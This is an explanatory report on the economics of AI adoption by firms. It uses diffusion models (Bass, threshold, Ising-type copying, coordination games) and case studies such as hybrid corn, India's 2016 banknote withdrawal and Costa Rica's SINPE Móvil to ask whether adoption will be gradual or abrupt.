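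Suppose all firms have passed their thresholds and k starts at 0.1 but doubles every year. The 10–90 time would be 3.3 years, compared with 22 years if k stayed at 0.1. The share of firms adopting each year would climb from 10% at the start to a peak of 29% in the third year, so the early years would look like the spread of a slow technology. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like past technologies.

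A long delay also builds up a backlog of firms that have yet to adopt. If AI carries 10% of firms past their thresholds each year and k is 0.2, then after ten years 43% of all firms have passed their thresholds but not yet adopted. Anything that suddenly raised k, such as a new law or a tool that made installation easy, would affect all of them at once. Suppose instead that every firm has already passed its threshold and k is 0.1. After three years 26% have adopted. If k then jumps to 1, adoption reaches 73% a year later, rather than 33%.

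Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide contains a small example. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The guide offers this as evidence that people can have a technology without using it. But then GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Users had not become more skilled or changed their habits. OpenAI had removed the step that was holding them up. (Changing a setting in a chatbot is, of course, far easier than reorganising a hospital.)

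A backlog also makes it harder to interpret statistics that show little disruption. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan recounted the journalist Derek Thompson's points in favour of their economic thesis: average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. One would expect those figures if AI were slow to spread, but also if a backlog were about to clear.

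### Obstacles that better AI doesn't remove

Those who expect slow change reply that most of the delay lies outside the AI system, so improving the system won't shorten it much. In Cowen's example, even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast regulators approved them. The guide cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not updating it are obvious. On this view, instant access to new models has removed one step and made diffusion only slightly faster.

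A calculation with successive steps supports them. Suppose a firm needs an average of one year to get a working product, then two to retrain and reorganise, then four to clear legal and regulatory obstacles. The length of each step varies randomly, like the wait in the equation above. If all firms start together, the 10–90 time is 10.7 years. If AI makes the first two steps ten times faster but doesn't change the third, the 10–90 time falls only to 8.8 years.

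Backlogs may also be harder to release than the example with k = 1 implies, because the firms in that example were all waiting for the same thing. Real hospitals, law firms and airlines wait on different regulators and professional bodies, so a new rule for one does not help the others. The drought of 1936 likewise did little to speed up the adoption of hybrid corn in Georgia. An economy-wide release would need something that weakened many of these obstacles at once. Competition from firms built around AI could do that in lightly regulated industries, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, safety rules and customers' caution to hold back even those firms.

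They don't claim that the delays are permanent. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who stop at the observation that clinical trials are slow, and ask whether testing drugs on computers could make trials faster. A successful reform of drug testing would raise k, and it would apply to every drug company at the same time. The guide also concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

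## The case that firms copying one another speed adoption up, sometimes suddenly

In the delay equation, a firm that would gain from AI has the same chance of switching each year however many others in its trade have already switched, but real firms watch each other. A dentist who hears that three nearby practices use AI to write up patient notes may start using it sooner, or may accept a system that she would otherwise have thought too unreliable. Copying shortens her delay in the first case and lowers her threshold in the second. Both effects make the adoption curve steeper, and the effect on thresholds, if strong enough, can also make adoption jump.

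### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of the first effect. Let A be the share of users who have adopted. Anyone who hasn't has a chance of p + qA of adopting in the coming year. The p part is the same however many others have adopted, and might come from advertising or press coverage, while q measures imitation. The share still to adopt is 1 − A, so

dA/dt = (1 − A)(p + qA).

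With q = 0 this is the delay equation again, with p in place of k and every firm already past its threshold.

*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, describes p as the behaviour of innovators and q as that of imitators. But the equation doesn't divide users into these groups. Everyone who hasn't yet adopted is equally likely to do so at any given moment, so imitation can produce an S-curve even if all users are identical. An S-shaped adoption curve is therefore poor evidence that thresholds vary.

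Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives

(p + qA) / (p(1 − A)) = e^((p + q)t),

which rearranges to

A(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p + q)t)).

New adoption peaks when (1 − A)(p + qA) is largest, which happens at A = 1/2 − p/(2q). Putting that share into the first of these two equations gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q).

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, 3% of potential users adopt per year at the start. Once a fifth have adopted, each of the rest has a 10.6% chance of adopting per year, so 8.5% of all potential users adopt per year. Adoption is fastest after ln(12.7)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted and another 11% are adopting each year. The table shows results for other values.

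| p | q | Peak (years after launch) | 10–90 time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | at launch | 73 |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 11.5 |

Imitation makes an enormous difference to the 10–90 time. Cutting p to a thirtieth, on the other hand, delays the peak by more than nine years but lengthens the 10–90 time by only two. A long quiet start says little about how steep the rise will be once it comes. (Estimating p and q from the first few years of AI use is much harder than running the model forwards.)

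The survey also covers an extension in which Bass and two co-authors added a common driver, multiplying p + qA by a factor that depends on price changes. If cheaper AI doubled that factor, everyone's chance of adopting would double and the rest of the curve would run at twice the speed. Another extension allows for users who give the product up. If a tenth of adopters quit each year in the example with q = 0.38, adoption would level off at about 76%.

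None of this makes adoption jump. In the original example, adoption never rises faster than 11 percentage points a year, because even a user surrounded by adopters has only a 41% chance of adopting within the year.

### One person's threshold in a crowd of a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) looks at choices, such as whether to join a riot, that depend on how many others have already made them. A person's "threshold" in the paper is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. This report calls it a social threshold to distinguish it from an adoption threshold.

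Suppose a crowd of 100 people has social thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would start and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people.

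The average social threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. A survey would find almost the same attitudes in both, yet the first crowd riots and the second has only one rioter. Average enthusiasm for AI among a country's executives could mislead a forecaster in the same way, because the spread of adoption depends on whether each early adopter raises the total enough to meet the next one's threshold.

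A wider spread of social thresholds can also increase adoption sharply. Suppose thresholds in a large industry follow a bell curve, and the average firm waits until 25% of the others have adopted. If the spread is 12 percentage points, adoption stops at about 4%. If it is 13 points, practically every firm adopts, because a few more firms have low thresholds and their adoption leads the rest to adopt.

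This is consistent with the finding that a varied population is harder to tip, because the two results assume different conditions. In Granovetter's model, nothing outside the crowd is changing, so someone has to be willing to go first, and a varied crowd is more likely to include such a person. If AI capability keeps rising, some firm will eventually cross its threshold anyway, and what matters is how many others follow it.

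### Varied firms that also copy

The random-field Ising model can be used to study how copying affects adoption. Physicists developed it for magnets in which each atom has its own preferred direction but is also influenced by an outside field and by neighbouring atoms. Michard and Bouchaud applied it to people, whose choices depend on a private leaning, a common driver such as price, and the choices of others. A person switches when the sum of these three influences passes a threshold.

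In terms of adoption thresholds, the pull from others works like extra capability:

A = F(C + J × A).

C is still capability on the log scale, F is the distribution of thresholds, and J is the strength of copying. With J = 1, seeing every other firm adopt would influence a firm as much as a 2.7-fold rise in AI's capability. With J = 0, the equation is the ordinary threshold model.

Copying works through a chain reaction. When capability rises slightly, a few firms cross their thresholds and switch. Each of them strengthens the pull on the others, which on average brings in n more firms, where

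n = J × f,

and f is the density of firms waiting at the current level. Those n firms bring in n² more, and so on. As long as n is below 1, the chain ends after 1/(1 − n) firms in total, counting the first.

Thresholds are most concentrated at the middle of a bell curve, where f is about 0.4 divided by the spread s, so n reaches 1 there when J is about 2.5 times the spread. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, gives the exact multiple for normally distributed thresholds as √(2π). This figure applies when adoption is counted from 0 to 1. Bouchaud's equations count it from −1 to +1, where the same condition gives 1.25. At half the critical J, each firm at the peak brings in half a firm, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of two including itself. The adoption curve's steepest slope is therefore twice what it would be without copying.

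Copying also shortens the 10–90 time. By the time adoption has gone from 10% to 90%, the pull from others has grown by 0.8J, so capability has that much less of the distance to cover:

10–90 time = (2.56 s − 0.8 J) / g, for J up to the critical value.

Here are the results for a spread of 2 and capability growth of g = 0.5 a year.

| J as a share of its critical value | Peak adoption rate (% of users a year) | 10–90 time (years) |
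|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 1/4 | 13 | 8.2 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 4.2 |
| 9/10 | 100 (briefly) | 3.0 |

When J is above the critical value, adoption jumps even though capability rises smoothly. If J is 1.5 times the critical value, adoption rises gradually to 18% and then jumps to 98%. Without copying, only about 6% of firms would have adopted at the level of capability where the jump happens.

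An equally small fall in capability would not undo the leap. In this example, with a spread of 2, conditions would have to worsen by a factor of about three before adoption collapsed again. If price drove adoption, an AI company that had attracted customers with subsidised prices could therefore raise its prices a long way and keep nearly all its customers.

Bouchaud also considers the case where all users are alike. As the cost of a new technology falls, nobody adopts it until adopting alone is worthwhile, even if everyone would have gained by adopting together much earlier. Once adopting alone is worthwhile, everyone does it. One of his remedies is to subsidise adoption in a single place and let it spread from there. Henry Wallace's salesmen did roughly this when they gave free hybrid seed to one farmer on each lane.

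Two of the model's assumptions exaggerate the danger of a jump in adoption. One is that every firm responds to total adoption. If firms watch only a few others, the possibility of a jump depends on how many they watch. Bouchaud reports that on a branching network where each member has two or three neighbours, no amount of copying produces a jump, but with four or more neighbours it can. Copying is therefore less likely to cause a jump among accountants who each compare notes with two friends than among accountants who all read monthly figures on the share of the profession using AI.

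The other assumption is that firms install AI as soon as they want it. Copying can make the share of firms that want AI jump, but if installation is slow, adoption will rise slowly even once every firm wants it. Copying can make adoption abrupt only if installation is quick, or if firms speed it up by copying one another's methods.

### Phones, births and applause

Michard and Bouchaud looked for signs of copying in three kinds of data. They rescaled the curves to give them all the same total change, then measured the height and width of the peak in each curve's rate of change.

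If people don't copy each other, and countries differ only in how varied their people are or how fast prices fall, then a peak half as wide must be twice as high, since the area under it is fixed. Height is therefore proportional to width to the power −1. Near the critical point, the sharp part of the curve no longer contains the whole change. The power there is −2/3, and a peak half as wide is only 1.6 times as high.

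| Data | Sample | Measured power |
|---|---|---|
| Falling birth rates | 12 European countries, 1950–2000 | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in use | 5 European countries, 1994–2003 | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Applause dying away | 17 recordings from one Paris concert studio | −0.64 ± 0.07 |

All three are close to −2/3 and some way from −1. The applause comes closest to a controlled experiment. Audiences of about 1,000 people sat in the same hall, each with their own idea of how long to clap, and few wanted to be the last one clapping. Some applause faded over more than ten seconds. Two endings were so abrupt that Michard and Bouchaud couldn't distinguish them from an instantaneous stop, which the model predicts when copying is strong.

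The evidence from phones is weaker than the small error suggests, since it comes from five points on a graph. A phone is also more useful when more people have one, so the result can't separate copying from network effects. All five countries also reached their peak within a few months of each other in 2000, which suggests a strong common cause.

Random errors in the measured widths can also flatten the slope of such a graph, moving it from −1 towards −2/3 without any copying. Michard and Bouchaud put the typical error in the heights and widths at about 20%. They don't claim much for any one of the three results and rest their case on the agreement between them. A fourth set of data, on crime in American states, was no help because the states had all behaved so similarly.

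Even taken at face value, the phone and birth-rate curves are smooth, which suggests that copying made the changes steeper without pushing them past the critical point. Only the applause changed suddenly, and people lose nothing when they stop clapping.

### What firms learn from each other

Young compares three ways firms can copy one another. Under contagion, a firm adopts after contact with another that already has. Under social influence, it adopts once enough others have. Under social learning, it adopts once others' results are good enough to convince it.

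Influence and learning could have opposite effects on AI adoption. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, which would encourage firms that adopt once enough others have. But few had seen it make a difference at their own firm, which would discourage firms that wait for evidence that it works. If firms mostly respond to results, a clear success at a few well-known companies could persuade more of them to adopt than another year of rising use.

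Young shows that each mechanism produces a differently shaped adoption curve. Under contagion, percentage growth in the number of adopters always slows. In the Bass example with q = 0.38, it is 138% in the second year, 77% in the third and 55% in the fourth. Differences between users reinforce the slowdown, because the most susceptible adopt first and those who remain are more resistant. Under learning, growth can speed up at first, as good results accumulate and persuade increasingly cautious users.

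Young applied the method to hybrid corn and found that the early growth in adoption looked more like learning than simple contagion. That fits Griliches's observation that farmers tested the seed on part of their land first. But the test works only if nothing outside the group is changing. The droughts of the 1930s came in the early years of adoption, and a shock like that also makes growth speed up. Griliches's fitted curves can't settle the question, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls.

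Firms that learn from one another's decisions without seeing the results may all make the same mistake. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose firms in an industry decide one after another whether to buy an AI system. Each has run a trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time, and can see what earlier firms decided but not how their trials went. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

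The first firm follows its own trial. If the second firm makes the same choice, the third should copy them even if its own trial suggests otherwise, because two earlier decisions outweigh one trial. Every later firm is in the same position, so trials no longer affect decisions and the evidence stops accumulating.

In this example the industry settles on the wrong choice about 37% of the time, hardly better than the 40% error rate of a single firm relying on its own trial. If 100 firms had pooled their trial results and followed the majority, they would have been right about 97% of the time. The cascade forms quickly because it needs only two matching decisions in a row. It is also fragile, because hundreds of firms may have bought the system based on two trials, and one convincing public report could lead them all to reverse their decisions.

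*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) cites research in which this kind of rational herding is enough to cause booms and busts. Copying can therefore make the number of firms that have bought AI rise abruptly without a comparable rise in output, and the number may fall again.

### AI firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland

Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024) published the largest study of copying in AI adoption, *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*. They collected the text of 1.14 million company websites in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and trained a language model to distinguish firms that had built AI into their products or operations from firms that only wrote about it. The model classified only 1.5% of firms as having built AI in. For 380,805 firms, they also used hyperlinks to other firms in the sample as a rough map of business relationships.

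Firms were more likely to use AI if a larger share of other firms in their region or industry did. When the industry share was 10 percentage points higher, a firm was about 2 points more likely to use AI, which is a large difference given that the average chance was 1.5%. The figure for regions was almost the same. Firms with links to other AI users were also more likely to use AI, especially when the links ran both ways. Two-way links to firms that only wrote about AI made no detectable difference.

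The map also suggests why copying might not spread AI through the whole economy. AI firms linked heavily to each other, often across long distances, but few held central positions in the wider network. Only 4% of all firms had a link to any firm that mentioned AI. Dahlke and colleagues think this clustering may explain why AI had spread so slowly overall. Adoption could be abrupt within such a cluster while the economy-wide total barely moved. The researchers add that large language models may help AI spread beyond the cluster, because firms need less expertise to use them.

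(Several of the researchers founded or worked for the company that supplied the data, but they found the same general pattern in a separate survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms.)

It is hard to know how much of this is copying. Suppose firms in two regions don't copy one another and adopt AI only if it is profitable for them. It is profitable for 30% of firms in the first region, which has a technical university and many engineers, and for 5% in the second. Firms surrounded by more AI users will then be six times as likely to use AI, just as if they had copied each other. Dahlke and colleagues leave each firm out when they calculate the share of AI users around it, which stops a firm from counting as its own neighbour but doesn't remove this problem.

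Dahlke and colleagues allow for firms' size, age and innovativeness, and for broad differences between industries and regions. But firms can still resemble their neighbours in ways that their websites don't show. A firm may also form links with AI specialists because it has already decided to use AI. They warn that their results are correlations from a single point in time and don't establish causes.

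A rough calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose the figures for region and industry measured copying and nothing else. If AI use rose by 10 points everywhere, each firm's own chance would rise by about 4 points, which makes n roughly 0.4. That seems safely below 1. But only about 2% of firms were using AI, and on a bell curve the crowd waiting at that point is about an eighth as thick as the crowd at the middle. By the middle n would be above 3, so adoption would have jumped long before. It would stay smooth only if less than about a third of the association came from copying. (Extending a bell curve from 2% of firms to all of them is a considerable leap in itself.)

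To isolate the effect of copying, a researcher needs something that pushes some firms towards AI without directly affecting their neighbours. Wallace's free seed came close to doing this among farmers. Farmers along a lane had much the same soil, weather and prices, so if the neighbours of a farmer with free seed switched sooner than farmers on lanes where nobody got any, copying would be the likely reason. But the salesmen chose who got the seed and may have picked the lanes where they expected to sell most. A software company could run a better test by giving free AI licences to randomly chosen firms and tracking what their competitors buy.

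## The case that adoption tips when its value depends on other adopters

With some technologies, one user's adoption raises the gain to others from adopting, which economists call strategic complementarity. For example, an AI agent that places orders by negotiating with suppliers' agents saves little time if the suppliers have no agents. This is different from a firm buying a machine because its neighbours have one, since the machine would usually do the same work for the firm if nobody else had it.

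Better information would reduce copying, because a firm that already knew what AI could do for it would have less to learn from others. But it wouldn't remove complementarity, since even a perfectly informed firm might wait if its agent would be nearly useless until its suppliers had agents too. An industry in this position can stay at low adoption for years and then tip, meaning that once adoption passes a critical point, each new adopter encourages others until adoption is high.

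### Two firms that gain only together

Suppose a supplier and its customer are each considering an AI agent to handle the orders between them. An agent costs $60,000 a year. It saves its owner $100,000 a year if the other firm has one too, and nothing otherwise. The table gives each firm's yearly gain, with the supplier's first.

| | Customer switches | Customer stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier switches** | $40,000, $40,000 | −$60,000, $0 |
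| **Supplier stays** | $0, −$60,000 | $0, $0 |

The supplier should switch if the customer will, and otherwise stay. The customer faces the same choice, so the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing its own decision alone. Both firms prefer switching together to staying together, but either outcome can last.

Switching costs a supplier $60,000 and saves it $100,000 if its customer switches too, so the supplier will switch only if it thinks the chance of that is above 60%. Doubling the saving to $200,000 lowers that threshold to 30%, but a supplier that is sure its customer won't switch still has no reason to. One industry could therefore adopt AI fully while another, with the same AI at the same price, doesn't adopt it at all.

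### Going first, and waiting to follow

In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether firms would still get stuck like this if they could move one after another. Suppose the supplier decides first and the customer sees its choice. If the supplier switches, the customer gains $40,000 by following. The supplier can foresee this, so it switches. With more firms, the last will switch if all the others have. The second-to-last firm can foresee that, so it will switch if those before it have, and so on back to the first. Farrell and Saloner showed that when firms know each other's preferences and would all gain from a joint switch, they all switch.

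The result changes when firms don't know each other's preferences. Suppose each firm knows its own saving, v, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from zero to $200,000. Each can switch this year or next and can't switch back. A firm that would save less than $60,000 never switches. Any other firm will follow a leader, so a firm that goes first has a 70% chance of ending up with a partner. Ignoring the cost of a year's delay, and working in thousands of dollars,

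gain from going first = 0.7v − 60

gain from waiting = q(v − 60),

where q is the chance that the other firm goes first. The two are equal for a firm with v = 120, if every firm above that level leads and q is therefore 40%. Firms that would save more than $120,000 lead, and those that would save between $60,000 and $120,000 wait to follow. If both firms are in the waiting group, neither moves, though both would gain. This happens to 9% of all pairs, or 18% of the pairs in which both would gain. Staying with an old technology in this way is called excess inertia.

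Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, identified another source of it. If users can switch only gradually, the early ones bear most of the cost of being incompatible with everyone else. Suppose 11 firms trade with each other, and each firm gains $10,000 a year for every partner on the same system. A new system is worth an extra $30,000 a year to each user, but only one firm can switch each year. The first firm to switch loses compatibility with its ten partners and is $70,000 worse off that year than if everyone had stayed. If the others follow, every firm ends up $30,000 a year better off, but the first firm doesn't recover its early losses until the 19th year.

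Firms can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a new ordering system would gain a retailer $40,000 a year and cost its supplier $70,000, but the supplier would lose $80,000 if it alone stayed on the old system. The retailer switches, knowing that the supplier will have to follow, and together they are $30,000 a year worse off. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum, and it is one way that adoption can be fast while its effect on output is poor.

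### Expectations and sponsors

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, explain where such effects come from. They can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when programmers write more software for a kind of computer that many people own, or when a popular car is easier to get repaired. In each case buyers have to guess how large the network will become, and a guess can be right simply because enough people share it. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a survey of this research, points out that these guesses may depend on history, such as past market shares, rather than on which product is best.

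A company that owns the technology can influence those guesses. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, call such an owner a sponsor. Without sponsors, the technology that is better today tends to win. If only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, the sponsored one may win even if it is worse, because the sponsor can sell cheaply to early users and charge more once the network has grown.

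AI has sponsors with a great deal of money. In the two-firm game, the company selling the agents could promise to refund the $60,000 to any firm whose partner didn't follow. If the firms knew each other's preferences, both would switch and the company would pay nothing. If they didn't, every firm that stood to gain could safely go first, but the company would pay a refund in 42% of pairs. A sponsor with enough money can therefore bring tipping forward. (A market can also tip from one AI supplier to another while total use of AI hardly changes.)

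### A technology and its users' inventions

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s, argued that improvements to such a technology and innovation by its users encourage each other. For example, a better AI model gives a hospital more reason to redesign how it schedules operations. Hospitals that have done so will pay more for the next model, which gives AI companies more reason to improve it, and the improvement also helps unrelated users such as law firms. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both producers and users to invest too little and too late, because neither group receives the full benefit of its investment.

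When sales fund research, capability, the common driver in the threshold model, grows faster as adoption rises. Hybrid corn may have worked this way, since seed companies paid for their research out of sales. Suppose thresholds have a spread of 2 and capability grows at g = 0.5 a year when nobody uses AI, rising in step with adoption to 1.5 when everybody does. Adoption then takes 5.5 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 10.3 years if growth stayed at 0.5. Adoption speeds up a lot but doesn't jump, because research takes time and capability still rises smoothly.

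Adoption could also get stuck at a low level if AI companies won't invest until users do. *Technology Adoption and Optimal Policy* (Alvarez, Buera and Trachter, 2026) shows that strong complementarities can keep an economy poor even when a coordinated push would lift it out of poverty. This seems unlikely to apply to AI in general at present, because developers are already spending heavily ahead of demand, but it could apply to particular trades for which nobody has built good tools.

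### How variety changes the result

The two firms in the game were alike, but this example has many different firms that trade with each other. Each firm's saving from an AI agent is $100,000 times the share of other firms that have one, plus a private amount that depends on the firm's own work and can be positive or negative. The private amounts are evenly spread over a range. The cost of an agent falls by $10,000 a year, and each firm expects the others to keep their current choices.

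| Range of private amounts | Cost at which the first firm switches | Cost at which the last firm switches | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | $0 | $0 | None (a jump) |
| −$30,000 to $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | None (a jump) |
| −$80,000 to $80,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 4.8 years |

With the narrower of the two ranges, every firm would gain from a joint switch as soon as the cost fell below $70,000, but nobody moves until it reaches $30,000, four years later, when the whole industry switches in a chain reaction. With the wider range, each new adopter brings in fewer than one other, so adoption has only one possible level at any given cost and rises smoothly. The dividing line is a range of $100,000 from lowest to highest, which is what full adoption by others is worth to a firm. (The critical strength of copying, J, comes from the same comparison.)

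Complementarity, like copying, speeds up adoption even when variety prevents a jump. Over the wider range, adoption takes 4.8 years to go from 10% to 90%, but it would take 12.8 years if every firm received the full $100,000 whatever the others did. *Migration Between Platforms* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2017) reaches a compatible result for users who get occasional chances to leave an old platform for a new one. When their preferences differ, some users delay switching and others never switch.

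Uncertainty has a different effect. In a global game, a type of model that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the same unknown payoff. Suppose the supplier and customer would each save the same amount by switching, but neither knows exactly how much. Below $60,000, neither would switch. Suppose also that above some very high figure, say $300,000, either would switch even if it expected the other not to.

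A firm whose estimate is just over $60,000 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is lower than its own. The other firm may well stay, so this firm stays too. That makes switching unattractive at a slightly higher estimate, and the argument repeats upwards. Starting from $300,000, the same reasoning works downwards. The two chains meet where a firm would switch given an even chance that the other does:

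½ × saving = $60,000, so saving = $120,000.

Below $120,000 both firms stay and above it both switch, so the model no longer has two equilibria. But this kind of uncertainty doesn't smooth adoption, because as AI improves, both firms still switch at almost the same moment, and later than would be best for them.

### India's banknote withdrawal

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced that the country's two highest-denomination banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. Banks couldn't hand out replacements fast enough, and cash remained short until about February 2017. People could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically.

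*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) studies how the cash shortage affected the country's leading digital wallet, an app that lets shops take payments by mobile phone. A small shop needed only a phone and a bank account and paid no fees, so cost and installation can't explain much of any delay in adopting it. But the wallet is worth little to a shop whose customers don't use it. The number of transactions rose by more than 150% in the first week and roughly doubled every week for the first month. Growth slowed when cash returned, but shops and customers kept using the app.

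Other events in India that winter, including government campaigns for electronic payment, could also have increased adoption. To isolate the effect of the shortage, Crouzet and colleagues compared about 500 districts. New notes reached each district through "chest banks", which store and distribute currency, and cash was scarcer where these banks held a smaller share of local deposits. In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the number of shops using the wallet rose by 20% more and the value of payments by 55% more.

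More new shops were still joining in the exposed districts in the spring, after cash had become plentiful again. This is the best evidence of complementarity in the study. If starting to use the wallet had only involved a one-off cost, the shops that had already joined would have stayed, but extra shops would have had no reason to keep joining. Most of the effect was also in the two most exposed fifths of districts, as expected if a district had to pass a critical point.

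Payments also grew more in districts closer to cities where many shops had used the wallet before November. There were nine such cities, and for every 50 kilometres farther a district was from the nearest one, the value of payments rose by 19% less. Crouzet and colleagues found no similar pattern in mobile phones or online loans, which suggests that the difference was not simply due to people near these cities liking new technology more.

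In their estimated model, complementarities account for about 45% of the lasting rise in adoption, and the shortage itself accounts for more than half. This split depends on the model, in which shops switch only at a limited rate. In a simulation, a shortage that was about half as severe and faded half as fast raised long-run adoption by roughly a further 20% and left smaller differences between districts. A short, sharp shock tips only the districts that are already close to the critical point.

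A common shock therefore started the rush, and complementarity kept it from reversing. AI adoption would need a similar shock to bunch in the same way, such as a sudden shortage of workers or a law requiring firms to file records in a form that AI agents handle well.

### Costa Rica's payment app

Costa Rica had no such shock. Its central bank launched SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money between phones, in May 2015, and by 2021 more than 60% of adults used it. *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) links the app's transactions to records of who worked together, lived near each other or belonged to the same family.

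Friends may use the same app because they are alike, so the paper looks at people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and found work elsewhere. Some joined colleagues who used the app more than their old ones had. A 10-percentage-point larger rise in the share of colleagues using the app made workers who hadn't used it before about 3.5 points more likely to start within six months. Their colleagues might only have told them about it. The 1,554 displaced workers who had already used the app are a more useful test because they knew it existed. For them, the same 10-point difference went with about 10% more transactions, though they had chosen their new employers, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

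These are sizeable complementarities, yet adoption rose gradually, both across the country and within typical neighbourhoods and families. Alvarez and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person's yearly benefit is

x(a + bN).

N is the share of people with the app, a reflects what it is worth without other users, b reflects what others' adoption adds, and x varies from person to person. Suppose x is evenly spread between 0 and 1, b is 1, and the app costs 0.25 a year. If a is 0.2, adoption can settle at zero or at 73%. If a rises slightly above 0.25, zero is no longer an equilibrium, so a small improvement in what the app does by itself can take adoption from zero to about 75%.

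That is what happens if each person's x is fixed. If x changes over time, as people move house or start sharing bills, they can benefit from waiting until the app is more useful to them and more of their friends have it. People reach that point at different times, so adoption is gradual even though complementarity is as strong as before. Adoption still started faster in the model than in the data. In a 2017 survey, only about 5% of adults knew of the app, so Alvarez and colleagues added word of mouth, as in the Bass model.

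*Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, by Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, reports that Brazil's Pix and Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil reached nearly all income groups within five years, while few people used Mexico's CoDi. These outcomes might reflect two equilibria, but the systems also differed in cost, bank coordination and early publicity, so the threshold for adopting CoDi may just have been higher.

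### Where AI has this structure

Agents that deal with other agents are the clearest case. If a tenth of firms have them and firms trade at random, both sides have an agent in only 1% of deals. That share rises to 25% when half of firms have agents and 81% when nine tenths do. Savings that need an agent on both sides therefore arrive later than adoption and rise more steeply. If adoption takes 10.3 years to rise from 10% to 90%, as in the earlier example with a spread of 2, the share of deals with an agent on both sides reaches 10% about three years after adoption does, then takes 8.4 years to reach 90%.

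Unlike wallets and telephones, however, AI agents can be used with partners who haven't adopted them. An agent can send an ordinary email to a supplier, read the invoice that comes back or fill in the form on the supplier's website. Suppose the agent in the two-firm game saved its owner $70,000 even when the other firm had none. A firm that switched alone would then gain $10,000, so each firm would switch whatever it expected the other to do, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. As AI gets better at working with partners who haven't adopted it, more of its uses should shift from tipping to ordinary thresholds.

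Shared protocols have a similar effect. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google said in spring 2025 that they would support it. A firm that follows a common standard can connect once rather than separately with each partner, and doesn't have to guess which AI company its partners will choose. Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that firms generally have good reasons to make their systems work together, so economies rarely get stuck with inferior technology. But a standard becomes more valuable as more software supports it, so its adoption can tip quickly even if the firms that use it adopt AI gradually.

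Reorganising a supply chain is harder to start alone. A carmaker could use AI to change its production schedule every hour, but even with an agent that writes good emails, it would gain little if its suppliers still planned deliveries a week ahead. Large buyers can solve this by contractually requiring suppliers to use AI. Hundreds of suppliers might then adopt AI at once, but different buyers would probably impose the requirement in different years.

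Competitive pressure is often given as a reason to expect a rush to adopt AI, but it can also discourage adoption. Rivals' adoption makes AI more attractive to a firm only if the firm can recover lost sales by following them. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a year at a profit of $10 each, and AI would save it $5 a unit for a yearly cost of $3,000. Adopting is worth $2,000 a year. If rivals adopt and permanently take half of the firm's sales, the saving falls to $2,500, which is less than AI costs. If adopting would win those customers back, it would also restore $5,000 of lost profit, making it worth $7,000.

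*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment to test whether firms plan to adopt more when they expect their competitors to. A Bank of Italy survey asked around 3,000 firms how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robotics, and most guessed far too low. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figures, and those firms then expected more of their competitors to adopt in future. For each extra percentage point of competitors they expected to adopt, their own planned use of robotics rose by 0.7 points. If every firm responded like that and carried out its plans, one extra point of adoption would grow to about 3.4 points, which is a strong effect but short of a jump.

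In the best direct test of competitive pressure, Cullen and colleagues found an effect on firms' plans for robots but no significant effect on their plans for AI, though they couldn't rule out a modest one. They recorded only plans, and according to the UCLA Anderson Review they didn't go back to see whether firms had carried them out.

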